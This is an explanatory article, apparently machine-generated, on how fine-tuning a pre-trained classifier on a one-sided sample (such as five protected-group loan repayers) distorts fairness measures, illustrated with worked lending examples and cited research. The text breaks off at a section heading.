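# Fairness when a pre-trained model is fine-tuned on biased data, such as only positive examples from a protected group

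## The problem: adapting a model with a few examples from one group and one outcome

Transfer learning reuses a machine-learning model trained on plentiful data for one task as the starting point for another task where data are scarce. A lender that opens in a new region, or a court that adopts a risk score built elsewhere, rarely has thousands of local cases with known outcomes, so a model that needs only a few is attractive. But those few may leave out most members of a minority, or include only the members who had one kind of outcome. In the extreme case, every local example comes from the protected group, the one that fairness rules aim to safeguard, and has the same positive outcome. Adapting a model on such a sample can change how it treats everyone, including people about whom the sample has no information.

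### Pre-training, fine-tuning and few-shot learning

The models discussed here are classifiers, which take a person's recorded features, such as income, age and past loans, and return a score. A threshold turns the score into a yes or a no. The score depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, an algorithm compares the model's predictions with known outcomes, combines the errors into a single number called the loss, and changes the parameters slightly to lower it.

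Pre-training runs this procedure on a large data set to produce the source model. Fine-tuning continues it from the source model's parameters, using examples from the new setting, called the target task. Each fine-tuning step replaces the parameters θ with θ − α∇L(θ), where L is the loss on the local examples, ∇L is its gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) and α is the step size. The make-up of the local sample matters so much because all the new information about the target task enters through L.

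Pre-training can greatly reduce the number of labels needed to adapt a model. *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (2026) describes a foundation model for payments (a large model pre-trained for reuse across many tasks). Its developers fine-tuned it for individual merchants with between 1% and 100% of the available labels. For both merchants tested, the pre-trained model fine-tuned on a quarter of the labels beat the same architecture trained from scratch on all of them.

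Few-shot learning adapts a model using only a handful of labelled examples, called the support set. This can be done by fine-tuning or by in-context learning, in which the model receives the labelled examples as part of its input and makes predictions without any change to its parameters. Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) compared 33 classification methods on 14 data sets of loan defaults in *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*. The newest in-context models had the best average results, with the largest gains where the sample was small or one outcome was rare. Baesens and colleagues think these models are attractive for new portfolios and new credit products, so a lender could plausibly try to use one in a new market with very little local data.

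### Groups, outcomes and three measures of fairness

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race or sex, on which fairness measures compare people. Here, A=0 marks the protected group and A=1 everyone else. Y is the true outcome, and Ŷ is the model's prediction. The positive outcome is the one coded as Y=1. It is usually the favourable one, such as a borrower repaying a loan, but conventions differ between papers. In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) code repayment as 0 and default as 1.

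The two groups and two outcomes form four cells: protected repayers, protected non-repayers, other repayers and other non-repayers. Common measures of group fairness compare the model's behaviour across these cells.

Demographic parity holds when the model labels both groups positive at the same rate, regardless of the true outcome: P(Ŷ=1 | A=0) = P(Ŷ=1 | A=1). Equal opportunity compares only people whose true outcome is positive and requires the same true positive rate in both groups: P(Ŷ=1 | A=0, Y=1) = P(Ŷ=1 | A=1, Y=1). Equalized odds adds the same condition for people with Y=0, so the false positive rates must also match. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes demographic parity as independence between the prediction and the attribute, and equalized odds as the same independence once the true label is known.

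Exact equality is rare, so researchers report how far a model falls short of it. They use either the difference between the two groups' rates, where 0 means equality, or the protected group's rate divided by the other group's, where 1 means equality. US employment regulators have traditionally used the "four-fifths rule", which treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of trouble.

### A lender with five examples

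Suppose a lender enters a region with 1,000 applicants, 500 from the protected group and 500 others. In each group, 300 would repay a loan and 200 would not. The lender brings a source model trained elsewhere, which would decide as follows.

| Cell | Applicants | Approved by the source model | Share approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected, would repay (A=0, Y=1) | 300 | 180 | 0.6 |
| Protected, would not repay (A=0, Y=0) | 200 | 40 | 0.2 |
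| Other, would repay (A=1, Y=1) | 300 | 240 | 0.8 |
| Other, would not repay (A=1, Y=0) | 200 | 60 | 0.3 |

The true positive rates are 0.6 for the protected group and 0.8 for the others, and the false positive rates are 0.2 and 0.3. The model approves 220 of the 500 protected applicants (0.44) and 300 of the 500 others (0.60). It is stricter with protected applicants, both those who would repay and those who would not, and it rejects 120 who would have repaid, compared with 60 in the other group.

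The gaps between the groups are 0.20 in true positive rates, 0.10 in false positive rates and 0.16 in approval rates. The corresponding ratios are 0.75, 0.67 and 0.73, all below four-fifths. The false positive rates show the smallest disparity when measured as a difference but the largest when measured as a ratio, because both rates are low. Since the two groups repay at the same rate, a model that approved exactly the people who would repay would satisfy all three measures at once.

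The lender cannot see this table. Its only local data are the files of five protected applicants who received loans and repaid them. Some selection process must have produced this sample, because a random draw would almost never do so. Three in ten applicants are protected repayers, so the chance that five applicants picked at random are all protected repayers is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%.

Slack, Friedler and Givental (2019) posed this version of the problem in *Fair Meta-Learning*. To test Fair-MAML, their method for learning from related tasks how to adapt fairly, they fine-tuned a small neural network on five examples, all from the protected group and all with the positive outcome. Their longer paper, *Fairness Warnings and Fair-MAML* (2020), motivates the problem with the case of a practitioner who has to build a new tool for predicting recidivism and has only a few examples of African-Americans,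 all previously labelled low risk.

Slack and colleagues use the K in "K-shot" learning for the total number of examples, whatever their labels, so a five-shot sample may contain only one label. In image recognition, K normally means the number of examples of each class, so every class is present.

The recidivism case has a further complication, because "low risk" may be an earlier assessor's opinion, whereas repayment in the lending example is something that happened. *Don't Throw It Away!* (Rateike, Majumdar and colleagues, 2022) uses university admissions to distinguish label bias from selection bias. The grades suffer from label bias if discrimination leads equally able students to receive different grades, and the data suffer from selection bias if the university sees grades only for the students it admitted. The labels in the lending example are correct, so its only problem is selection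 bias.

### How such samples arise

Often an earlier decision determines which outcomes can be recorded. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, after *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) by Lakkaraju and colleagues, which uses the example of bail. A court finds out whether a defendant fails to appear only if a judge first released that defendant. The same problem arises in lending. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls consulting for a microlending company whose loan officers generated the data. The records showed who was right when an officer had approved a loan and the algorithm predicted default, but not when the officer had refused a loan the algorithm would have approved, because there was no repayment to observe. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists other examples in diagnostic testing, child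 welfare, hiring, policing and content moderation.

Suppose the lender had used the source model in the new region for a while. Its records would show 220 loans to protected borrowers, 180 repaid and 40 in default, but no repayment data for the 120 protected applicants who would have repaid but were refused. Every repayer in the records is someone the model approved, so the true positive rate computed from the records is 180 out of 180 for the protected group and 240 out of 240 for the others, and the real gap of 0.2 disappears. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that the equal-opportunity gap is always zero when measured only on accepted people, whatever its true size. Demographic parity can still be measured, because the lender knows whom it refused and needs no repayment data to count refusals.

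Credit analysts use the term "known good-bad" approach for treating accepted customers as if they were the whole population. Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, warn that evaluating a model on the wrong population can be highly misleading, especially for fairness measures. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) adds that a model that is provably fair on past borrowers may not be fair on applicants. Accuracy suffers too, because accepted customers are the people the old model rated safest, and Kozodoi and colleagues note that tests on them overstate how well a scorecard will perform. They could avoid this problem because they had a rare set of loans that a lender had approved at random.

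Selective labels alone do not usually produce a sample with only one outcome, because some approved borrowers default. But a small sample can contain only repayers by chance. If the lender pulled five files at random from the 220 protected borrowers whom the source model would approve, all five would be repayers about 36% of the time. If a cautious loan officer had picked borrowers who repay 95% of the time, the figure would be 77%. Neither selective labels nor sample size explains why the other group is missing, but a pilot scheme open only to protected applicants would.

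Curation is a second way such data arise. A community organisation that wants the lender to serve its members might hand over only the files of clients who repaid. *Addressing Missing Sources with Adversarial Support-Matching* (Kehrenberg, Bartlett and colleagues, 2022) lists curation, tight budgets and censorship, deliberate or not, among the reasons why labelled data are missing for particular groups.

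Finally, some records contain only one kind of case. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) points out that medical files list the diseases doctors have diagnosed and usually omit the ones a patient does not have. Databases of facts contain only true statements, and a click on an advertisement shows interest while the lack of a click shows very little. Ecologists' sightings of a species are also "presence-only" records, which *Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2024) also finds in epidemiology and marketing. In most of these fields, the researcher also has a large pool of unlabelled cases, such as patients without the diagnosis or places without a sighting. Many remedies depend on such a pool, which the lender with five files does not have.

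One-sided data can also contain too many unfavourable outcomes for a protected group. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax administration wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, and its risk model rated people without Dutch nationality as more likely to cheat. Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024) report in *How to be fair?* that the model's data relied heavily on tips from citizens. They consider it plausible that Dutch citizens reported foreigners more readily than compatriots who did the same thing, which would have left the data with too many records of non-Dutch residents labelled as fraudulent.

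### Three degrees of skew

Favier and colleagues offer a way to describe all these samples, in which each case in the population enters the data set with a probability that depends only on its cell. The sample's skew depends on those four probabilities, especially on whether any is zero. The counts below are invented for the lending example.

| Labelled examples in the sample | Under-representation | Missing-cell sample | Positive-only sample |
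|---|---|---|---|
| Protected, repaid | 15 | 25 | 5 |
| Protected, defaulted | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Other, repaid | 300 | 300 | 0 |
| Other, defaulted | 200 | 200 | 0 |

Under-representation is the mildest of these. The sample has few protected borrowers, but it includes both repayers and defaulters. In the table, each protected applicant had a one-in-twenty chance of entering the sample whether or not they repaid, so the group's repayment rate in the sample is still the correct 60%. Estimates from 25 people will be noisy, but more data of the same sort would improve them. If repayers had been more likely to enter than defaulters, the rate would be too high. Under Favier and colleagues' assumption, selection multiplies a group's odds of repayment by a constant, which is the repayers' chance of entering divided by the defaulters' chance.

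In a missing-cell sample that divisor is zero. Every protected borrower in the sample repaid, and this would be so whether the group's true repayment rate was 90% or 10%. More data from the same process would not help. Kehrenberg and colleagues call this situation "subgroup bias" and stress that it can occur even when the group looks well represented in the data set overall. A classifier trained on such data can also learn a shortcut. In their example with coloured digits, every 2 in the training set is purple and every 4 is red or green, so a classifier can sort the digits by colour without learning their shapes, and then misclassify a purple 4. In the lending sample, membership of the protected group perfectly predicts repayment. If the sample had lacked protected repayers instead of protected defaulters, membership would have perfectly predicted default, so the direction of the error depends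 on which cell is missing.

A positive-only sample from one group covers just one of the four combinations of group and outcome. Because neither group nor outcome varies within the sample, it can't show any link between them, even a false one. Some people within that one combination may also be more likely to be sampled than others. Bekker and Davis observe that whether a sick person sees a doctor depends on income and on the severity of the symptoms, so diagnosed patients aren't representative of everyone who is ill. Similarly, borrowers approved by a strict loan officer probably have higher incomes or longer credit histories than most of the 300 applicants who would repay. The lender has to base any assumptions about the other 700 applicants in the region on the source model or some other kind of data.

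## What a positive-only sample can and cannot reveal about fairness

The lender's five files all come from one of the four cells, so they are draws from P(X | Y=1, A=0), the distribution of the recorded features X among protected applicants who would repay. In statistics, data identify a quantity if an unlimited supply of the same kind of data would determine its value. Files like these identify a model's true positive rate for the protected group, because the lender could run the model on enough of them and calculate the share it approves. They do not identify the share of protected applicants who would repay, the features of those who would default, or anything about the other group.

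Even estimating the true positive rate requires assuming that every protected repayer had the same chance of entering the sample, which Bekker and Davis call "selected completely at random." This assumption fails if, for example, the files come from customers whom the source model approved. The calculations below assume that it holds.

### Which cells each measure needs

Coston and colleagues write each measure of disparity as a difference between the model's average predictions for two sets of people, defined by group, outcome or both. This makes it easy to list the cells needed to compute each measure. The table also includes predictive parity, which holds when the same share of approved people repay in each group.

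| Quantity | Cells it depends on | What the lender needs besides the five files |
|---|---|---|
| Protected true positive rate | Protected repayers | Nothing |
| Protected false positive rate | Protected non-repayers | Protected defaulters, or unlabelled protected applicants and the group's repayment rate |
| Protected approval rate | Both protected cells, in their true proportions | Unlabelled protected applicants |
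| Demographic parity gap | All four, in their true proportions within each group | Unlabelled applicants from both groups |
| Equal opportunity gap | Repayers in both groups | Repayers from the other group |
| Equalized odds gaps | All four | Repayers from the other group and defaulters from both |
| Predictive parity gap | All four, in their true proportions within each group | Outcomes for approved applicants in both groups |

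The five files are enough for the first row only. The formulas in *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (Gao and Gronsbell, 2025) show why. Gao and Gronsbell calculate each group's true and false positive rates from three averages: the share of people the model approves, the share who are truly positive, and the share who are both. The false positive rate is the share approved minus the share who are both, all divided by one minus the share who are truly positive. In a positive-only sample everyone is truly positive, so the formula gives zero divided by zero.

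Ordinary loan records contain the outcomes of approved applicants, so they would supply the last row. But the result would be falsely reassuring, because the source model comes close to predictive parity (82% of the protected applicants it approves would repay, compared with 80% of the others) while failing the three main measures.

### Two regions that produce the same five files

Suppose the source model approves applicants with strong credit histories and rejects those with weak ones. In each of two regions, 60% of protected repayers have strong histories. Among the other group's repayers, the share is 80% in Region 1, as in the lending example, and 60% in Region 2. Any set of protected repayers, whether five or five thousand, is equally likely to come from either region.

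The regions nevertheless require different classifiers. The table compares the true positive rates of two rules.

| Rule | Region 1: protected, other | Region 2: protected, other |
|---|---|---|
| Approve strong histories | 0.6, 0.8 | 0.6, 0.6 |
| Approve strong histories, plus a random half of protected applicants with weak ones | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.6 |

The first rule satisfies equal opportunity only in Region 2, and the second only in Region 1. A lender who corrected the source model in Region 2 would create a gap of 0.2 where there had been none. The only rules that satisfy equal opportunity in both regions are those that ignore credit history when judging the other group, such as approving everyone. Because the five files are equally probable in both regions, no training method can choose correctly between the two rules without an assumption or other data.

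### What five correct predictions are worth

The five files provide only a little evidence about the protected group's true positive rate. The unchanged source model, which approves 60% of protected repayers, would get all five right with probability 0.6⁵, or about 8%. That probability rises to 33% for a model that approves 80% of them and to 100% for a model that approves everyone, so the least selective model is the most likely to get a perfect score.

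After five successes out of five, the exact 95% confidence interval for the true positive rate runs from 0.48 to 1. At the lower end, five successes in a row would have a probability of 2.5%. The interval includes both 0.6 and 0.8, so the lender cannot rule out that the model treats protected repayers as strictly as before. The lender would need seventeen successes out of seventeen to raise the lower end above 0.8.

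*Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?* (Ji, Smyth and Steyvers, 2020) uses a Bayesian method for small samples. The method starts by treating every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then updates on the counts. Five successes out of five give an estimate of 0.86 and a 95% interval from 0.54 to almost 1. The other group has no data, so its estimate stays at 0.5, with an interval from 0.025 to 0.975. If the lender mechanically compared the two, it would conclude with 86% probability that the model favours protected repayers, but only because of the starting assumption about the other group.

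### Adding unlabelled applicants and a repayment rate

Suppose the lender also has the files of all 500 protected applicants, without outcomes. It can run the source model on them and find the approval rate s, which is 0.44. Let q be the group's base rate (the share who would repay), t its true positive rate and f its false positive rate. Approved applicants are either repayers or non-repayers, so s = qt + (1 − q)f, and therefore

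f = (s − qt)/(1 − q).

With q = 0.6 and t = 0.6, this gives (0.44 − 0.36)/0.4 = 0.2, the correct value. *Assessing Binary Classifiers Using Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Claesen, De Smet and colleagues, 2015) gives the same calculation in counts. The model approves 220 people, of whom 180 are repayers, so the other 40 come from the 200 non-repayers.

The base rate has to come from outside the sample. Claesen and colleagues give the example of diabetes, where many patients are undiagnosed but the medical literature reports how common the disease is. A lender might find regional repayment statistics, but these usually describe people who received loans, and the lender needs the rate among all applicants from the protected group.

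An error in q can change the estimated false positive rate considerably. The lender would estimate 0.28 if it assumed a q of 0.5, but 0.14 if it assumed 0.65. Claesen and colleagues prove that the estimate always falls as q rises for a model that ranks people better than chance, so a lender who knows only a range for q can still calculate a range for f. They also warn against the common shortcut of counting every unlabelled case as negative, which here would mean setting q to zero and would give an estimate of 0.44. In one of their examples, raising the assumed share of positives from 0 to 10% reversed the order of two models on a standard measure of how well they rank positives above negatives.

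With only five labelled files, however, t is the least reliable input. If the source model approved all five, the lender would estimate t as 1, and the formula would give a false positive rate of −0.4, which is impossible. In fact, t cannot exceed 0.73, because the model approves only 220 people and there are 300 repayers. Combining this limit with the lower end of the confidence interval for t puts f between 0 and 0.38, so the model could approve anywhere from none of the defaulters to more than a third of them.

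If the lender knew t but not q, the same reasoning would show that q is at most s/t, an upper bound that Bekker and Davis give for any classifier. They explain that the data cannot determine q without a further assumption, such as that some recognisable type of applicant always repays. If two models have the same true positive rate, the one that approves fewer applicants has the lower false positive rate, whatever the base rate.

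If some people are wrongly labeled positive, the correction also requires knowing what share of the labeled positives they make up, as Jain, White and Radivojac (2017) show in *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*. This would affect the "low risk" labels in the recidivism example.

Measuring demographic parity does not require outcomes, so the lender can use unlabelled applicants from both groups, if it has enough of them. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* how extreme a small group's results must be for a test at the 5% level to detect a disadvantage. When a model rejects half of the population, the test needs at least nine rejections in a group of ten. The source model rejects 48% of all applicants and 56% of protected ones, so ten protected applicants chosen at random would include nine or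 more rejections only about 3% of the time. When a model rejects 90% of the population, the test cannot detect a disadvantage in a group smaller than 35, even if the model rejects every member.

### Estimating gaps from a few labels

Estimating gaps in true or false positive rates requires far more data, because only some of the people in each group count towards each rate. Ji and colleagues simulated a population in which the smaller group made up 20%, a fifth of each group was positive, and the groups' true positive rates were 95% and 90%. An auditor would need at least 96,000 labelled cases to have a 95% chance of estimating that gap of 0.05 to within 0.01.

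Researchers have therefore tried combining a few labels with many unlabelled cases. Ji and colleagues use the labels to correct the model's scores within each group, so that a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance of a positive outcome. They then use the corrected scores in place of the missing outcomes. With ten labels from a standard data set on income, the average error in a small neural network's estimated accuracy gap between men and women was 5.1 percentage points, compared with 19.7 using the labels alone. With 200 labels from a recidivism data set, the error in the gap in true positive rates fell from 10.0 points to 1.9. Some of their comparisons have no labels-only estimate, because the labelled sample contained no positive cases from one of the groups.

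This method assumes that the correction follows a particular mathematical curve. When Gao and Gronsbell simulated data that violated this assumption, the method understated the gap in true positive rates. Its 95% intervals contained the true gap only about 70% of the time with 400 labels, and less than 40% of the time with 1,000, because the intervals narrowed around the wrong value. Gao and Gronsbell's own method uses more flexible curves and includes terms that keep the estimate correct in large samples even if the curve is wrong. They tested it on a model that detects depression from hospital discharge summaries, with 872 labelled patients and 28,766 unlabelled ones. Compared with using the labels alone, their method reduced the variance of the estimated gaps between White and non-White patients by at least 43.5%. Neither the gap in true positive rates nor the gap in false positive rates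 was statistically significant.

In *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data*, Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025) use even fewer labels. They combine the scores of several classifiers on 20, 50 or 100 labelled cases and 1,000 unlabelled ones to estimate how the scores are distributed among positives and among negatives. Their estimates of measures such as accuracy had errors 5.1 times smaller than estimates from the labelled cases alone. They mostly measure overall performance, but include a case study of subgroups.

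All three methods assume that the labelled cases come from the same population as the unlabelled ones, which is false for the lender's five files. Given five repayers and no defaulters, Ji and colleagues' method would push the scores upwards and overestimate how many applicants would repay. Gao and Gronsbell's method also requires enough labelled data in every group. The lender could learn a lot from it with a few hundred randomly chosen applicants whose outcomes were known, but the method cannot recover the three missing cells.

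The data used for pre-training might fill those cells, if the lender can assume that the new region differs from the old one only in limited ways. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) covers the case where each group's base rate changes but the distribution of features among people with the same group and outcome does not. A model's true and false positive rates then stay the same, so a model that satisfied equalized odds in the old region still does in the new one. Demographic parity and predictive parity can change. The lender can estimate each group's new base rate from unlabelled applicants, which would supply the missing q. The five files provide only a weak test of whether the feature distributions are unchanged, and only for one cell.

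Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, study the trade-off between accuracy for each group and fairness between groups when some outcomes are missing. Without an assumption about why outcomes are missing, the data generally confine the trade-off to a range. The data determine it exactly if people with missing outcomes resemble those with known outcomes who have the same recorded features, and if every kind of person has some chance of a known outcome. Even without these assumptions, when they measure accuracy by classification errors and fairness by demographic parity, they can sometimes show that an existing algorithm is inefficient whatever the missing outcomes are, and construct one that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair.

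For the lender, the range would be too wide to help. The source model rejects 280 protected applicants and approves 220. Even if the lender knew that exactly 200 protected applicants would default, all 200 could be among those the model rejects or among those it approves, so the false positive rate could be anywhere from 0 to 1. The lender also can't make the assumption that would give a unique answer, because only protected applicants who repaid could enter the sample.

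### Why a held-out set with the same skew misses the fault

Developers usually train a model on part of their data and test it on the rest. This test can show that the model has memorised its training examples, but it cannot detect errors on people missing from the whole data set.

Suppose the lender had fifty files of protected repayers and used half for fine-tuning and half for testing. Everyone in the test half is a repayer, so accuracy there is the true positive rate. The source model would score about 60%, and a model that approved every protected applicant would score 100%. Among all 500 protected applicants, however, the source model is more accurate. It correctly classifies 180 repayers and 160 non-repayers, or 68%, while the model that approves them all is correct only for the 300 repayers, or 60%. Approving them all also raises the group's false positive rate from 0.2 to 1. If the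 other group were treated as before, the gap in false positive rates would grow from 0.1 to 0.7, but the test would show only an improvement.

A held-out part of a missing-cell sample is somewhat more useful. If only protected defaulters are missing, the lender can compare the two groups' true positive rates but not their false positive rates. If only protected repayers are missing, the reverse is true.

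Skewed test data can mislead even when it includes both outcomes for both groups. In *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, Kallus and Zhou (2018) simulated 100,000 loan applicants and hid the outcomes of those an earlier policy had refused. They then set a separate approval threshold for each group so that true positive rates matched among applicants with known outcomes. For any given threshold for the advantaged group, the disadvantaged group's threshold was higher than it would have been if everyone's outcomes had been used. They explain that harsher screening can leave a group's accepted members with unusually high scores, so a strict threshold appears to approve enough of them. A test on the same records would show equal true positive rates even though the rates in the full population were unequal. Reweighting the records can correct for this, but only with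 benchmark data on the population the model will serve.

With unlabelled applicants from the protected group, a lender could at least detect a model that approves everyone, even without having seen a single default. If the fine-tuned model approves all 500 protected applicants and the lender knows that only 60% of them would repay, then 200 of those approvals must go to people who would default.

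## What fine-tuning on such a sample does to the model's decisions

Ordinary fine-tuning on five positive examples pushes a model towards approving everyone, because nothing in the loss penalises a high score. How quickly this happens and whose decisions change first depend on how many training steps the lender runs, which layers it retrains, and how the data record group membership.

### Why positive labels push scores up

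Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight, then adds the results and a constant called the intercept. The total, z, is the logit. The model converts it into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), so a logit of 0 gives a probability of 50%. A neural network classifier usually ends with the same calculation, using learned features instead of the recorded ones.

The usual loss, cross-entropy, is −log p for an example with a positive label and −log(1 − p) for one with a negative label, where p is the predicted probability of a positive label. Its gradient with respect to the logit is p minus the label, which is 1 or 0. This gives p for a negative example, so training lowers the logit, and p − 1 for a positive example, so training raises it. The steps on positive examples shrink as p approaches 1 but never change direction. With only positive labels, a model that gave everyone a probability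 of 1 would have a loss of zero.

Yu, Rawat and colleagues (2020), in *Federated Learning with Only Positive Labels*, describe a similar collapse when many devices train a shared model without pooling their data. Each user has examples of only one class, such as images of their own face. Training then rewards the model for placing each example close to its own class, but never for keeping it away from the others, so the best solution puts every example and every class at the same point. They note that this happens with any loss function. *Federated Learning with Only Positive Labels by Exploring Label Correlations* (2024) gives the same explanation for models that can assign several labels to one example. In the 2020 method, a central server prevents the collapse by pushing the classes apart. This is possible because the users together cover every class, whereas the lender has no source of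 examples of defaulters.

To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose a simplified source model calculates z = −1.6 + 3h + 0.3A, where h is a credit score between 0 and 1, and approves anyone with a probability of at least 0.5. Protected applicants (A=0) need a credit score of 0.53, while others need 0.43. For simplicity, assume all five borrowers in the sample have a credit score of 0.6. Their logit is 0.2 and their probability is 0.55, so the gradient is −0.45.

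With a step size of 0.3, which Slack and colleagues used in their test with five examples, the intercept rises by 0.3 × 0.45 = 0.135. Each weight rises by that amount times the value of its feature, so the weight on the credit score rises by 0.081. This changes the decision for a protected applicant who has a credit score of 0.5 and would default. Before the step, the model gave this person a probability of 0.475 and rejected the application. Afterwards the probability is 0.519 and the model approves it.

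A single step changes only decisions near the threshold, but after 28 steps this model approves every possible applicant in both groups, including those with a credit score of 0. The training loss falls from 0.60 to 0.09 over the same period, so a developer watching only the loss would think training was going well.

Everyone's score rises here because no feature is negative. In a linear model, a training step on one person's example changes another person's logit in proportion to 1 + x·x′, where x·x′ is the sum of the products of their matching features. Many developers rescale features to average zero. For someone very unlike the five borrowers, x·x′ can then be below −1, which lowers that person's score.

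### How the coding of the group changes the result

Slack and colleagues code the protected group as 0. If a model uses that code as a feature, fine-tuning on the five files changes the feature's weight by 0.135 × 0 = 0. It still raises the intercept, which applies to everyone. For an applicant from the other group with a credit score of 0.4, who would also default, the model's output rises from 0.475 to 0.517. That applicant gets a loan, although the sample contains nobody from that group.

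Other codings give different results. The source models in this table all make identical predictions before fine-tuning, and both applicants start at 0.475.

| Code for the group | Change in group weight | Protected defaulter after one step | Other defaulter after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected 0, other 1 | 0 | 0.519 | 0.517 |
| Protected 1, other 0 | +0.135 | 0.552 | 0.517 |
| A separate indicator for each group | +0.135 for protected, 0 for other | 0.552 | 0.517 |
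| Protected −1, other +1 | −0.135 | 0.552 | 0.483 |

With a separate indicator for each group, the protected group's logit rises by 0.135 through the intercept and by another 0.135 through its own indicator. With codes of −1 and +1, the changes in the intercept and the group weight add up for protected applicants but cancel out for the others, so the defaulter in the other group stays below the threshold. With enough training, the model approves everyone under the first three codings. Under the −1/+1 coding, it still rejects applicants in the other group who have a credit score of 0, however long training continues.

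*Fairness Implications of Encoding Protected Categorical Attributes* (Mougan, Alvarez and colleagues, 2022) examines another common method, target encoding, which replaces a group's name with the average label of its members. Its example uses five people from COMPAS, a data set of criminal defendants. The only African-American has a label of 1, so the code for African-Americans is 1 and the code for Caucasians is one third. A common safeguard blends each group's average with the average for the whole sample. This would help with a missing-cell sample, where the overall average is below 1. In a positive-only sample the overall average is also 1, so the group's code stays at 1 after blending.

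### When other features reveal the group

Even with the group column removed, the update can favor the protected group. Suppose 80% of protected applicants, 20% of others and four of the five borrowers live in a certain postcode, and the source model gives the postcode no weight. One step raises that weight to 0.135 × 0.8 = 0.108. Protected applicants then gain an extra 0.086 on average, and others gain an extra 0.022. Protected applicants who live elsewhere gain nothing extra, while other applicants in the postcode gain the full 0.108.

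Similarity matters in much the same way in a neural network, although the network has no single weight for a postcode. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) shows that one training step changes the prediction for another example by an amount that depends on the error on the training example and on how similarly the two examples' outputs respond to changes in the parameters. In a network that recognises handwritten digits, a step on an image of a 4 made the network more likely to label a 9 as a 4, but had almost no effect on the prediction for a 0. The largest increases are therefore likely to be among people whose files the network processes similarly to those of the five repayers. These people may include defaulters from the protected group as well as members of the other group.

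Ren also found that these effects built up over repeated steps and then faded as training converged. The training data included correctly labelled 9s, which eventually corrected the error, but the lender has no labelled defaulters to correct its model.

### Changes to the features themselves

In a neural network, the lower layers turn the recorded data into features, and the last layer, or head, combines them into a score. Full fine-tuning changes all the layers at once. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) explains how this can harm predictions for people unlike those in the fine-tuning data.

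Kumar and colleagues analyze a network with two linear layers, f(x) = vᵀBx, where B produces the features and v is the head. Every update to B is a combination of the training inputs, so the features change only in the directions those inputs cover. Data pointing in other directions produce the same features as before, but the head has adapted to the changed features and predicts poorly from the unchanged ones. They prove that, with good pre-trained features and a new head that starts from random or zero weights, the error on sufficiently different data stays above a fixed level throughout training, so stopping early does not solve the problem.

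The paper's remedy is to train the head first, with the other layers frozen, and then train all the layers. The head already fits the existing features when full training begins, so those features need to change much less. The table shows average accuracy in image recognition. The shifted data differ from the fine-tuning data in style, place or the types of object shown.

| Layers trained | Accuracy on similar data | Accuracy on shifted data |
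|---|---|---|
| All at once | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Head only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Head first, then all | 85.7% | 68.9% |

In one test, which resembles the lender's move to a new region, models were fine-tuned on satellite images from North America and tested on images from Africa and Europe. Accuracy in the new places was 32.0% after training all layers at once, 36.6% after training only the head, and 36.8% after training the head first and then all layers. Full fine-tuning did better than head-only training when the test data closely resembled the training data. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) similarly warn in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts* that changing more parameters on a small data set can erase what the model learned in pre-training, and that which information matters depends on the type of shift.

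The lender risks the most distortion if it replaces the head, for example because the source model predicted something other than repayment. Kumar and colleagues point out that a well-aligned head may avoid the extra error, so keeping the source model's head is safer. But training the head first does not stop scores from rising when all the labels are positive. In the worked example, only the weights of a final layer changed, and the model still ended up approving everyone. Nothing in the five files would train a new head to reject anyone.

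Later experiments suggest that fine-tuning may harm a model's decisions more than its features. In *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated*, Mai, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned image classifiers already trained on many classes, using only half of those classes in a new style, such as sketches. On two data sets of sketches and other renditions, average accuracy rose from 23.5% to 81.3% on the included classes and fell from 23.8% to 3.5% on the absent ones. The features had become better at separating the absent classes from one another, but the model gave the included classes such high logits that it rarely chose an absent one.

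Adding the same constant to the logit of every absent class recovered much of the loss. Mai and colleagues estimated the constant in two ways, and the two estimates raised accuracy on absent classes to 30.5% and 54.0%. The second estimate reduced accuracy on the included classes more, to 60.1%. The lender's equivalent fix is a stricter approval threshold. After 28 steps, the model in the worked example approves everyone but still gives higher scores to people with better credit scores, so a higher threshold would again separate strong applicants from weak ones. However, both ways of estimating the constant compare several classes within the fine-tuning data, and the lender's data contain only one.

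Mai and colleagues also found that training the head alone worked worse than training every layer. This is consistent with the earlier results, because the earlier study used test images from styles or places absent from fine-tuning, while in this one the absent classes appeared in the same new style as the included classes. Features learned from the included classes were therefore useful for the absent ones. Protected defaulters in the new region may share its income levels and employers with the five repayers, so full fine-tuning could improve the features for them too. But the benefits were smaller when fine-tuning covered few classes, and five files from one class offer very little to learn from.

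### Missing-cell samples turn group membership into a shortcut

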